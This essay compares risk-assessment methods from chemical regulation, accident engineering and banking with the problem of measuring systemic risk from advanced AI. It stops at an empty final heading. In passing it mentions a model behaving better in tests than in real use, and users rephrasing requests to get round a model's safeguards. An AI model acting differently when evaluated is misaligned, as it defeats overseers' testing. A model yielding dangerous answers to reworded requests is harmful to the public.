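# Measuring systemic risk from advanced AI with methods from chemicals, finance and data security

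## Risk, uncertainty and what makes a risk systemic

Risk assessment means estimating what harm an activity may cause, how likely the harm is and how large it would be. Chemical regulators, banks and data-security teams have done this for decades, each with their own methods. Researchers and lawmakers now want similar estimates for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the products that companies build on them. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of such models to assess "systemic risks". People disagree about whether these risks can be usefully quantified, and part of the disagreement is about what words mean. Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, appointed a committee to define "risk". After four years, the committee gave up and advised each author to choose a definition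 and explain it.

### Risk as a set of scenarios

Kaplan had by then proposed a definition himself, together with John Garrick, and engineers still teach it. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that anyone who asks about a risk is asking three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does go wrong, how bad are the consequences? One answer to all three is a triplet $(s_i, p_i, x_i)$: a scenario, its probability and the damage it does. The risk is the complete set of such triplets,

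$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, \dots, N.$$

A hazard, unlike a risk, is a source of danger regardless of how likely it is to cause harm. In Kaplan and Garrick's illustration, the ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in a liner. Similarly, an AI model's skill at finding software flaws is a hazard, and the size of the risk also depends on who can use the model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) criticise published attempts to estimate AI risk because most stop at measuring capabilities. They point out that a capability score is an input to a risk model. It doesn't give the amount of harm or its likelihood.

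People often shorten the definition to "probability times consequence", which gives the expected loss, or the average loss per year over a very long run. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, presents this average as one of several measures that can be calculated from the set of triplets. Kaplan and Garrick thought it was misleading to define risk this way, and two hypothetical risks show why.

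| | Smaller accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in any year | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one event in a century | 63% | 0.01% |

Both risks kill one person a year on average, though neither ever kills exactly one person. A city can prepare for the smaller accident with ambulances and hospital beds, but the same preparations would be nearly useless in the catastrophe. The last row matters just as much for measurement. A century of records will probably include the smaller accident, so an analyst who has its probability badly wrong has a fair chance of finding out. The records will almost certainly not include the catastrophe, and this would be almost as likely if its true probability were ten times higher.

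Kaplan and Garrick's remedy was to report risk as a curve showing, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. The analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities from the worst scenario downwards. For the smaller accident, the curve is level at 1% as far as 100 deaths and then drops to zero. For the catastrophe, it stays at one in a million as far as a million deaths. That far end is the tail, and tail risk is the risk of rare, very large losses. Because the two curves cross, neither risk is plainly bigger than the other. An analyst can still rank them by weighting each level of damage and taking an average. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this, but warned that it loses a great deal of information.

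Expected loss is a useful measure for an insurer with thousands of separate policies, because good and bad luck cancel and the insurer pays out close to that amount each year. Losses to civilisation as a whole can't average out this way, because there is only one civilisation.

### When the probabilities are missing

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight described three ways of arriving at a probability. A person can calculate the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die without throwing it. An insurer can't calculate the chance of a building burning this way, but can use the share of comparable buildings that burned in the past, which statisticians call a base rate. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do some calculations, but the decision is so particular that there aren't enough similar cases to count successes and failures. He has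 to rely on an estimate, and he has no sound way to work out how likely it is to be wrong.

Knight kept the word "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes across a group is known, and called the manufacturer's position "uncertainty". Economists now use "Knightian uncertainty" for cases where the possible outcomes are known but there is no sound basis for assigning them probabilities. Someone who leaves a steady job to join a friend's new restaurant faces this kind of uncertainty. The restaurant may or may not survive its first three years, and survival rates for restaurants in general are only a limited guide to its chances. Such partial guidance is consistent with Knight's view, because he wrote that cases range gradually from near-identical fire risks to wholly unique judgements, and that the pure extremes never occur in practice.

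A century later, the British economists Kay and King (2020) revised Knight's distinction in *Radical Uncertainty*. They call uncertainty "resolvable" if someone can remove it by looking up the answer or can describe it with a known probability distribution, as with a roulette wheel. They call everything else radical uncertainty, including vague questions, ill-defined problems and the many cases where people do not even know what kinds of thing might happen. The term is broad enough to include the Covid-19 pandemic, which many people had expected in outline, so it also covers much of what Knight described.

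The narrower sense, in which the list of possible outcomes is incomplete, is more useful for judging methods because it describes a separate problem, one that better probability estimates cannot fix. A household that first connected a computer to the internet in 1995 could have listed a large telephone bill and perhaps a virus as risks, but not a ransom demand payable in bitcoin, a currency that did not exist until 2009.

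Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that frontier AI suffers from both gaps, and they compare it with medicines. When a regulator worries that a new drug may damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage is, how to detect it and what it costs, but not how often a given dose will cause it. Medicine took more than a century to build the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tests and reporting systems behind that knowledge. With frontier AI, they argue, many of the possible harms have neither happened nor been imagined, so it makes little sense to distribute probabilities over a set of events that nobody can list. Their proposal involves systematically writing scenarios to identify more of these harms.

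Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the US government's 1975 assessment of nuclear power, raised the same objection. They said they worried less about the accidents on its list than about the ones its team had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick gave two answers. First, the alternatives to building reactors also have unimagined consequences, so an incomplete list is not enough reason to reject reactors. Second, analysts can add a scenario $s_{N+1}$, named "other", and estimate its frequency as they would for any other scenario, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The evidence always includes the fact that no "other" scenario has happened yet.

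The strength of that evidence depends on how much operating experience it covers. If unlisted disasters strike at a constant average rate of $\varphi$ per year, the chance of $T$ quiet years is $e^{-\varphi T}$. Ten quiet years have a probability of about 90% if the true rate is one disaster a century, and almost 100% if it is one in a million years. They therefore raise the odds in favour of the safer hypothesis by a factor of only 1.1. An industry with a hundred similar plants collects a thousand plant-years in the same decade, and a thousand quiet years raise the odds by a factor of about 22,000. So the "other" category is useful where there is long experience with many similar installations, but it does very little for a young technology. It also leaves the third question unanswered, since there is no estimate of damage for a scenario that nobody has imagined. Garrick himself later named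 incompleteness as the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis.

### Can one always give a number?

Many statisticians and economists reject Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. The disagreement comes from an old dispute about what a probability is. On the frequency view, a probability is the share of repeated trials that have a given outcome, such as the share of dice throws that come up six or of buildings that burn. A one-off event has no frequency, so on this view it has no probability. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti instead took a probability to be a person's degree of belief, which shows in the bets that the person would accept. Anyone can have a degree of belief about a one-off event, so on this view it can always be given a probability.

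The Dutch book argument shows that such numbers are not arbitrary. If Anna puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and the chance of a dry day also at 60%, then to her a ticket that pays £1 if it rains is worth 60p, and so is a ticket that pays £1 if it stays dry. She buys both for £1.20, collects exactly £1 and loses 20p whatever the weather. If her two figures added up to less than 100%, an opponent could buy both tickets from her at her prices and be certain to profit. *Uncertainty measures* (Cuzzolin, 2021) formally sets out de Finetti's principle of coherence, which requires that a person's stated probabilities never expose them to a sure loss of this kind. Degrees of belief that meet this requirement obey the ordinary laws of probability. After the Second World War, Leonard Savage and Milton Friedman brought the idea into economics, and Friedman declared Knight's distinction invalid.

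Kay, in an article also called *Radical uncertainty*, answers that sensible people turn down most bets, not least because whoever offers one probably knows more than they do, and that "I don't know" is often the rational reply. This is a convincing account of how people behave, but it is less help to a government that must either permit a technology or forbid it, since either choice is a bet on an unknown outcome. Knight conceded more to the other side than his followers tend to, insisting that people do form probability judgements about unique cases and even judge how far to trust them. He wrote that in a single isolated decision it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable.

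The betting argument shows that people can state a probability even when they lack data, and that it is fair to expect an expert's probabilities to be consistent with each other. But consistent probabilities can still be inaccurate. One forecaster might put the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 0.1% and another at 30%. If each assigns the remaining probability to "no catastrophe", no bookmaker can use those probabilities to construct a set of bets on which either forecaster loses money whatever happens. The betting argument therefore cannot show which forecast is closer to the truth.

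Kaplan tried to close this gap with what he called evidence-based probability. He held that the number should depend only on the evidence, processed through Bayes' theorem, so that two people with the same information must arrive at the same figure. This works well when evidence is plentiful, because the evidence outweighs whatever the two believed at the outset. When it is thin, as in the case of the ten quiet years, the starting belief (the "prior") largely determines the result. Cuzzolin counts the need for a prior, even when nothing justifies one, among the serious limitations of Bayesian reasoning. For policy, whether a number exists matters much less than whether it is well founded, meaning that different evidence would have produced a different number.

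An urn makes the possibilities concrete. Three people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back.

- Ben knows that the urn holds fifty red balls and fifty black ones. His 50% for red reflects chance variation only, and further draws teach him nothing. After ten reds in a row he still says 50%.
- Carla knows that the balls are red or black but not in what proportion. If she begins by treating every proportion as equally likely, she too says 50%. After ten reds she says 11 in 12, or about 92%. Hers is uncertainty about the law behind the draws.
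- David has not been told what is in the urn. He may assume balls, and put his hand on a wasp. That is ignorance, and no revision of the odds between red and black would have warned him.

Ben and Carla both start with 50%, so a decision-maker learns little from that figure alone. Kaplan and Garrick proposed showing the difference with a probability curve over the unknown frequency, which would be a spike at one half for Ben and flat for Carla. Other theories that Cuzzolin surveys replace the single figure with a lower and an upper bound, and the distance between them shows how much information is missing. Neither the curve nor the bounds capture David's problem.

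Touzet and colleagues attribute most of the uncertainty about AI risk to scarce historical data, outside researchers' limited access, and models whose inner workings even their developers cannot fully explain. Better research could narrow some of that uncertainty. Carpenter and colleagues put more emphasis on harms that no one has thought of yet. The two diagnoses are compatible, but they call for different remedies, since more measurement can reduce the first kind of uncertainty but does not help with an unforeseen harm until someone identifies it as a possibility.

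### Two meanings of "systemic"

In finance, a systemic risk is one that spreads. For example, a bank fails and cannot repay what it borrowed from other banks. Those banks take losses, the weakest of them fail too, and depositors elsewhere begin to withdraw their money. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the idea through the financial literature. In a much-cited definition they include, George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott refer to breakdowns in an entire system as opposed to its parts. Steven Schwarcz, writing after the 2008 crisis, described an event that sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. In these accounts, connections make the risk systemic, and a bank whose own books are sound can still fail because of its connections to others.

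European digital law uses "systemic" differently, with an emphasis on size: how capable a model is, how many people a service reaches and how much of society the harm would affect. In the AI Act, the word refers to large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, places systemic-risk duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

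A risk can be systemic in one of these senses without the other. If a small group used an AI model to plan a poison-gas attack that killed several thousand people in one city, the harm would be on the scale of a society. But the gas would disperse by evening, and no institution would have failed because another one failed. The tools bank supervisors use to track losses from one balance sheet to the next would therefore not detect the harm.

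Hacker and colleagues want a concept that covers both. They ask how large the damage is, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether it can be undone, and which connections let it cascade. They also object to tying systemic risk to the most advanced models. If hundreds of employers and lenders rely on the same biased language model, its errors distort decisions across whole sectors, even if the model is not at the frontier. This objection is strong for finance's meaning of systemic risk, because the harm in this example spreads through wide adoption, which tests of a model's abilities do not measure. It is weaker for the poison-gas case, where much of the risk depends on those abilities.

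The chosen meaning determines what an analyst has to find out. To estimate contagion, she needs to know who depends on whom and how much strain each can bear before failing. For the gas attack, she needs the chance that someone tries, the chance that the attempt succeeds with and without the model's help, and the number of people exposed. Other methods need counts of past incidents or a list of the ways a machine can break. Chemical regulators, banks and data-security teams can usually get the inputs for their own methods, which is in large part why those methods work for them. Each proposal to borrow a method therefore raises the question of which inputs it needs and whether they are available for AI.

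## How chemical risks are assessed and what carries over to AI

*Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as REACH, requires a company to supply data on what a chemical does before making or importing a tonne or more of it a year in the European Union. Article 5 is headed "No data, no market". The company pays for the tests and registers the results with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). From ten tonnes a year, it must also assess whether the risks are under control in every use it has identified. Annex I, reproduced in reachonline.eu's *General Provisions for Assessing Substances and Preparing Chemical Safety Reports*, sets out the procedure.

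### From a laboratory test to a limit

The assessor first identifies hazards, which an earlier EU regulation, from 1994, defined as the adverse effects that a substance has "an inherent capacity to cause". She checks whether the substance burns or explodes, whether it causes cancer or harms unborn children, and what it does to life in water and soil. If she finds that it isn't dangerous, she can stop. Otherwise she needs to know how much of it does harm.

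For a river, ECHA's *Guidance on information requirements and chemical safety assessment* (2008) calls for short-term tests on algae, water fleas and fish, which stand for plants, plant-eaters and predators. A typical result is the concentration that kills half the animals in the test. Suppose the fish are the most sensitive, and half of them die at 1 milligram per litre. That concentration obviously can't be the limit for a river. The assessor therefore divides it by an "assessment factor", in this case 1,000, to get the predicted no-effect concentration (PNEC):

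$$\text{PNEC} = \frac{1\ \text{mg/l}}{1{,}000} = 0.001\ \text{mg/l} = 1\ \mu\text{g/l}.$$

Next comes exposure. The assessor describes the conditions of use, including any safety measures, in what REACH calls an exposure scenario, and estimates how much of the substance escapes and where it goes. Say a factory sends 200 grams a day to a treatment works that removes 80% of it. The remaining 40 grams enter a river that carries 100 million litres a day, so the predicted environmental concentration (PEC) is 0.4 micrograms per litre. The last step is to compare the two figures:

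$$\frac{\text{PEC}}{\text{PNEC}} = \frac{0.4}{1} = 0.4.$$

EcoShape's *PEC PNEC approach* explains that a ratio above 1 indicates a potential risk. The river's ratio of 0.4 is below that threshold. Without the treatment works the ratio would be 2, and the company would have to cut its emissions, or refine its data and calculate again. For people, assessors compare exposure with a similar limit, the derived no-effect level.

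Regulators look for a gap between the exposure they expect and the lowest level at which they have reason to worry, and they use the assessment factor to make that gap wide enough. The ratio is not a probability, so a ratio of 0.4 doesn't mean a 40% chance of harm, and it can't be used to answer Kaplan and Garrick's second question, how likely the harm is.

The factor is a conventional allowance for ignorance, and it is larger when the company knows less. According to ECHA, it has to allow for differences in results between laboratories, differences between species and between individuals, slow damage that short tests miss, and the possibility that a real ecosystem may be more sensitive than animals in a tank.

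| Test results available for fresh water | Assessment factor |
|---|---|
| Short-term tests on algae, invertebrates and fish | 1,000 |
| One long-term test, on fish or water fleas | 100 |
| Long-term tests at two levels of the food chain | 50 |
| Long-term tests at three levels of the food chain | 10 |

These are default values, and assessors can depart from them if they have evidence. For seawater, the factor can be as high as 10,000.

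More testing can therefore raise the limit. If long-term tests at all three levels find no effect up to 0.1 milligrams per litre, the assessor divides by 10 and the limit rises to 10 micrograms per litre. But the tests may also lower the limit. If the most sensitive species is unaffected only up to 0.002 milligrams per litre, the limit falls to 0.2 micrograms, which shows that even a factor of 1,000 was too small. The river that passed before now fails with a ratio of 2.

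ECHA warns that a test with few animals or highly variable results can miss a biologically important difference and so find "no observed effect". A poor experiment can therefore produce a higher "safe" concentration than a good one would.

### Substances that do not go away

The calculation depends on the substance breaking down or thinning out. If a lake receives a kilogram a day of something that halves every ten days, the amount in the water levels off at about 14 kilograms. If the substance takes twenty years to halve, the amount keeps rising for decades, towards 10,500 kilograms. Animals may also store it in their bodies and pass it up the food chain. The highest doses can therefore turn up years later and far from the factory, which a laboratory test lasting a few weeks can't reproduce.

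REACH has a separate procedure for such substances, which it calls PBT (persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic) or vPvB (very persistent and very bioaccumulative). Annex I states that the usual assessment of their long-term effects and the estimation of long-term exposure "cannot be carried out with sufficient reliability". Under ECHA's guidance, the company instead compares the substance with fixed criteria and, if the substance meets them, estimates how much of it escapes at each stage of its life and by what routes. The company must then use that information to minimise emissions and exposure, and recommend measures to its customers that do the same.

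The criteria concern measurable properties. For example, a substance counts as bioaccumulative if its concentration in aquatic animals is more than 2,000 times that in the surrounding water. The vPvB category requires only persistence and accumulation, not evidence of toxicity, because by the time anyone discovered a toxic effect it would be too late to remove the substance.

The usual method fails for another reason with some cancer-causing and gene-damaging substances: the data may not reveal any dose without effect. Annex I then requires a qualitative judgement of how likely the safety measures are to prevent harm. In both cases, the company must still control the risk, even without a number.

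### Accidents at chemical plants

Safety engineers use scenarios and frequencies to assess accidents such as a burst storage tank, as opposed to routine releases such as 40 grams a day into a river. They list the ways a plant could release its contents, estimate how often each would happen, and calculate how far the gas, fire or blast would reach. The frequencies come from failure records for tanks, pipes and valves, which engineers often combine in fault and event trees.

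Individual risk is the chance that a person who is always at one spot, without protection, dies from an accident there within a year. If accident $i$ happens $f_i$ times a year and kills a person at that spot with probability $p_i$, then

$$\text{individual risk} = \sum_i f_i\, p_i.$$

Suppose a chlorine tank ruptures once in 100,000 years, the wind carries the gas towards a particular house one time in ten, and the gas kills half the people it reaches there. The risk at the house is 1 in 2 million a year. *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning* (van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues, 2013) describes a Dutch policy based on an individual risk limit of 1 in a million a year. The authorities allow no houses or schools where the risk is higher.

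Individual risk does not depend on how many people live nearby. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* illustrates the problem with a car that has a technical fault. If the fault kills 1 in 100,000 users a year, many drivers might accept it, since ordinary traffic is more dangerous. A thousand such cars would kill one person every hundred years, while ten million would kill a hundred people every year, although each driver's risk is the same in both cases.

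Engineers therefore also calculate societal risk, which they show on an F-N curve, a version of Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve with deaths as the measure of damage. It gives the frequency F of accidents that kill N people or more. A hypothetical plant with three possible accidents has three points on its curve:

| Accident | Deaths (N) | Frequency of this accident | Frequency of N or more deaths (F) |
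|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe leak | 2 | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 800 years |
| Fire | 10 | 1 in 5,000 years | 1 in 4,000 years |
| Gas cloud | 60 | 1 in 20,000 years | 1 in 20,000 years |

Britain's criterion is that an accident killing 50 or more people should not happen more than once in 5,000 years. This plant meets it comfortably. By 2009, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had estimated that about 50 of some 1,400 major-hazard sites did not meet it. Failing to meet the criterion did not automatically lead to enforcement. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of these sites, describes a policy of not enforcing risk reductions where the risk is purely societal and relying on operators to take low-cost measures voluntarily.

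Results may also depend on who does the assessment. The Dutch and French institutes RIVM and INERIS assessed the same store of flammable liquids using their own national methods. They chose different scenarios and gave them different probabilities, but largely agreed on the area where vulnerable buildings should not stand. Their agreement is reassuring, but they probably agreed because both teams were dealing with the same well-understood fires.

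Some authorities put less weight on frequencies. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* describes planning for the "worst credible accident", on the reasoning that protection against it will also be enough for smaller ones. The analyst excludes accidents they consider too improbable. The approach is workable partly because a tank can't release more than it holds, which limits the damage.

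### AI has hazards but no dose

Tests of what an AI model can do are the closest equivalent to hazard identification. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark of dangerous answers, but states that its list of hazards "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm".

Even at this step, AI only partly resembles chemicals. Benzene has the same properties in every barrel, so one good test is valid for all of them. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that other companies can retrain an AI model or connect it to new software, and either change can alter its risks. It is then unclear which product the original test covered, or whether reports of harm from one version apply to another. Carpenter and Ezell also note that a model may behave better in tests than in use. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes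 listing every possible harm from AI as intractable, so the problem of the incomplete list arises here too.

Dose is harder to measure. For some harms one can at least imagine a measure, such as hours spent with a chatbot that may be making its users lonelier. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* argues that AI harms can build up as chemical exposures do, using the example of software that ranks job applicants. A slightly low ranking is easy to miss, but a candidate who gets one every time may lose as much as one whom the software openly rejects. Hours of use would be a poor measure for the poison-gas attack in the previous section, however, because one correct answer to a capable chemist could do more harm than a million answers to schoolchildren.

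An assessment factor divides a no-effect level, which can't be defined without a dose. Dividing a model's 40% score on a chemistry exam by 1,000 gives 0.04%, but that figure is meaningless because nobody has shown that harm shrinks in proportion to the score or stops below a certain score. Toxicologists also disagree about how harm depends on dose. The essay on forever chemicals recounts the long argument over whether radiation is harmful at any dose or only above a threshold, a choice that can change risk estimates by orders of magnitude. But both sides of that argument agree on how to measure dose, while most AI harms have no agreed equivalent of dose.

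Exposure is easier to describe when an AI system is used for a single task. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes assessing risk only within a defined "operational envelope", which serves the same purpose as an exposure scenario. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) separates hazard from exposure, vulnerability and the measures that counteract harm, and applies the scheme to software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. For such software, an assessor can find out which courts use it and how many defendants it affects. A general-purpose model's uses aren't limited in this way, since the same model may write poems and break into computers.

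People can also work against an AI model's safeguards. Someone looking for a dangerous answer can rephrase the question until the model gives it, whereas a river dilutes a chemical regardless of what anyone intends. REACH exposure estimates assume that safeguards work, and an AI estimate that made the same assumption could be badly wrong.

The methods for chemical plants need failure frequencies and a limit on how much can escape, such as a tank's capacity, but not a dose in the same sense. AI has neither a long record of comparable failures nor an equivalent limit. The distinction between individual and societal risk does apply to AI, at least as a warning. If a chatbot had a 1 in 10 million chance per year of contributing to a given user's death, no user would have much reason to worry, but with 500 million users it would contribute to about 50 deaths a year.

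### Data before marketing

The duty to supply data does not depend on these missing quantities. A 2020 blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, borrows this duty directly from REACH. For well-defined uses such as facial recognition and self-driving cars, companies would register their systems, test them by agreed protocols and document their safety. They would also share data and testing costs, as chemical companies do to avoid repeating animal tests. The post describes the idea as a thought experiment and questions how many AI systems have data needs similar enough for the sharing to work.

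*Certified Safe* (2024) considers a rule, modeled on American drug law, that would require developers to show that their most capable models are safe before deploying them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also argues for shifting the burden of proof to developers, because the company that creates a danger usually holds most of the information about it. The history of PFAS, known as "forever chemicals", supports this reasoning. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont saw signs that low doses enlarged the livers of rats, but the company suppressed the evidence, and public researchers took decades to reach the same findings.

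*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* would keep AI products off the market until their potential harms "are fully understood", which is much more than REACH demands. Where information is missing, Annex I of REACH requires the company to write "This information is not available" and justify the statement. Few chemicals would be on sale if their makers had to understand them fully. The parts of REACH that could realistically carry over to AI are its standard list of tests, which grows with the amount produced, and its requirement to state what information is missing.

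Carpenter and Ezell raise broader objections to making AI developers seek approval before marketing. Drug regulators can see which firms are running trials, but AI development isn't reliably visible in the same way. A failed drug also does no harm if it is never released, whereas thieves could steal an unreleased model, or its developer could use it unsafely. A duty that begins at sale would miss these risks. REACH leaves a similar gap because it regulates scientific research more lightly than commercial production, normally for quantities below a tonne a year. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) uses REACH's definitions to suggest that work on scaling up AI capabilities could count as product development, so less of it would fall under a research exemption.

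These are strong arguments against copying drug approval wholesale, but Carpenter and Ezell don't claim that approval is impossible. The largest training runs need so much computing power that data-centre operators could notice them, and a market with few developers would be easier to supervise. Their arguments are also weaker against requiring developers to hand over data than against giving a regulator a veto, because a regulator who can't yet judge whether a model is safe may still learn a lot from the developer's tests.

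Such a duty still needs enforcement. In its *Decision on a Compliance Check* for one registered substance, ECHA ordered companies to supply missing data, some by December 2025 and the rest by March 2029. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in the United States in 2008. Five years later, the drugs' makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

### Margins and hazard classes

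The rule that less evidence calls for a wider margin can carry over to AI, although the figure of 1,000 can't. A developer who has run only a few automated tests could bring in safeguards well before a model seems dangerous. One who has also given outside experts time to look for hidden abilities could wait until the model is closer to that point. Another rule worth borrowing from Annex I is that the study giving most cause for concern normally sets the limit, and a company must justify using a different one. Applied to AI, this would stop a developer from averaging away one alarming result among ten reassuring ones. The width of the margin would remain a matter of judgement, because AI researchers have much less to compare than toxicologists, who can see how far the results of short and long tests tend to differ across many substances.

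A margin of this kind also gives the company a reason to fill gaps in the data quickly, because missing data makes the limit stricter. This helps with an old complaint about risk assessment. According to the essay on forever chemicals, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader feared that ever finer measurement would become a permanent excuse for delay.

The rules for persistent chemicals are a better model for the worst AI hazards than the ratio of exposure to effect, because they let regulators act on a property of the substance when they can't estimate the risk. An equivalent rule for AI might require strict access controls for any model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, even if nobody can say how likely an attack is. Some developers already follow rules of this form, with capability thresholds that set the level of ability at which specified safeguards begin. The comparison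 is closest for models whose weights, the numbers that make them work, are free to download, because nobody can recall the copies. The copies also don't decay, whereas even the most persistent chemicals eventually do.

The main difficulty is defining the class. Testing whether an AI model "guides a novice" is much harder than testing whether a substance's concentration in an organism is 2,000 times that in the surrounding water, and even chemical classifications are sometimes wrong. A project for the German Environment Agency, UBA (2020), re-examined existing classifications and found strong indications that eight substances might be persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT), although 57 of those it reviewed had been classed as non-PBT.

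Rules of this kind can also be too blunt. In 1958, the US Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned any food additive shown to cause cancer in people or animals at any dose. When the Food and Drug Administration used it against artificial sweeteners based on rat studies, critics objected that the rats had eaten unrealistic amounts. REACH's duty to minimise emissions is more flexible, because a company can keep using a persistent chemical if it keeps the chemical contained. The equivalent for AI would be to give vetted laboratories access to a dangerous model while withholding it from the public.

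## How finance measures systemic risk and what carries over to AI

Bankers measure harm in money and usually have records of thousands of similar loans, so they can estimate both how likely a loss is and how large it would be. The ratio of exposure to effect can't do this for a chemical. Bankers also have separate measures for losses that spread from one bank to another. Economists developed most of these measures after the 2008 financial crisis.

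### From one loan to the worst year

For a single loan, a bank multiplies three numbers to get its expected loss (EL):

$$\text{EL} = \text{PD} \times \text{LGD} \times \text{EAD}.$$

The probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower stops paying, usually within a year. Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower would owe then, and loss given default (LGD) is the share of that amount the bank would not recover. If a borrower owes £200,000, has a 2% chance of defaulting and has a house whose sale would recover 60% of the debt, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.4 × £200,000, or £1,600. The bank covers this by charging more interest.

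This is the "probability times consequence" that Kaplan and Garrick distrusted, and bankers don't rely on it alone either. To absorb losses in years much worse than average, they hold capital, which is funding from a bank's owners, who bear losses before depositors do. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, has a formula meant to give banks enough capital to survive credit losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. The formula assumes that one common factor, roughly the state of the economy, pushes all borrowers towards default together.

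Two statistics describe these bad years. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a bank will not exceed with a stated probability, such as 99%. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the remaining cases, here the worst 1%. Take a bank with only three possible results in a year:

| Loss in the year | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| £10 million | 4% |
| £200 million | 1% |

The expected loss is £2.4 million. The 99% VaR is £10 million, because the loss is £10 million or less in 99 years out of 100. The 99% expected shortfall is £200 million. If the worst loss grew to £2 billion, VaR would still be £10 million.

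VaR can also make spreading risk look dangerous. Suppose each of two unrelated loans has a 0.9% chance of losing £100 million. Each has a 99% VaR of zero, but the chance that at least one fails is 1.8%, so together they have a VaR of £100 million. The expected shortfall of a combined portfolio, by contrast, is never more than the sum of the expected shortfalls of its parts. *Marginal expected shortfall* (Chen, Furman and Lin, 2025) describes a planned change in capital rules for market risk, from VaR at 99% to expected shortfall at 97.5%. For the bank in the table, that change would raise the figure from £10 million to £86 million. However, expected shortfall depends on the size of the rarest losses, which a bank knows least about.

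### Measures for banks that fail together

A supervisor who worries about contagion needs to know how one bank's losses relate to everyone else's. Economists have proposed several measures, each of which assumes that something has already gone wrong:

| Measure | What it takes as given | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| CoVaR | One bank is in distress | VaR of the whole financial system |
| Marginal expected shortfall | The market is having one of its worst days | Average loss on one bank's shares |
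| SRISK | The market has fallen steeply | Capital that one bank would lack |

Analysts usually estimate all three from share prices, and for SRISK they also need the bank's debts.

*CoVaR* (Adrian and Brunnermeier, 2016) compares the system's VaR when a bank is in distress with its VaR when the bank is in its median state. If a bad day for the market means a 5% fall when the bank is in distress and a 2% fall when it is in its median state, the paper attributes the difference of three percentage points to the bank. An analyst can also reverse the condition and calculate the bank's VaR when the market is in distress. *Systemic Risk Surveillance* (Dimitriadis and Hoga, 2026) describes banks as transmitters of risk in the first calculation and receivers in the second. It defines distress as a loss at or beyond the bank's VaR, because the original condition in *CoVaR*, a loss exactly equal to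 VaR, leaves out the worst days.

Brownlees and Engle (2011), in *Volatility, Correlation and Tails for Systemic Risk Measurement*, explain marginal expected shortfall as the loss that a bank's shareholders should expect if the whole market fell substantially. Chen and colleagues found that an analyst who knows each firm's own distribution of losses, but not how the losses move together, can say very little about this figure. In the worst 5% of market outcomes, a firm's average loss could be as high as its average in its own worst 5% of cases, and the only general lower limit is its average in its own best 5%. Even careful studies of each firm separately therefore reveal almost nothing about the systemic part of the risk, and the same is true of safety tests that examine one AI model at a time.

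SRISK converts a fall in share prices into a shortage of capital. For example, suppose a bank owes £900 billion, has shares worth £100 billion, and must hold equity of at least 8% of its debt and equity combined. If a crash cuts the value of its shares by 60%, the bank has £40 billion of equity but needs about £75 billion (8% of £940 billion), so it is about £35 billion short. If it had owed only £400 billion, it would still have had enough equity after the same crash. SRISK therefore depends on a bank's size and debt as well as the riskiness of its shares.

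Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, found that Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were already among the top contributors to systemic risk in early 2005, more than three years before Lehman failed. Adrian and Brunnermeier calculated that a forward-looking version of their measure from the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the systemic risk that appeared in 2007–09. These are respectable results, but researchers obtained them after the crisis, when they knew which episode a good measure should have caught. In a note for the Federal Reserve (2020), economists also argued that SRISK is generally too low because it allows a capital surplus in one hypothetical crash to cancel a shortage in another. A bank that would be £30 billion short in half of all crashes and have £30 billion to spare in the other half therefore scores zero.

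### Stress tests

In a stress test, supervisors describe a severe but plausible recession, with figures for variables such as unemployment and house prices, and banks work out whether their capital would last. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the test covers the scenario and the damage, but nobody has to estimate the likelihood.

Supervisors also use reverse stress tests, which start from a bank's failure and work backwards to the events that could cause it. These tests are useful when nobody can list the dangerous scenarios in advance, although the people running them still have to think of the causes.

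### Calm years and short records

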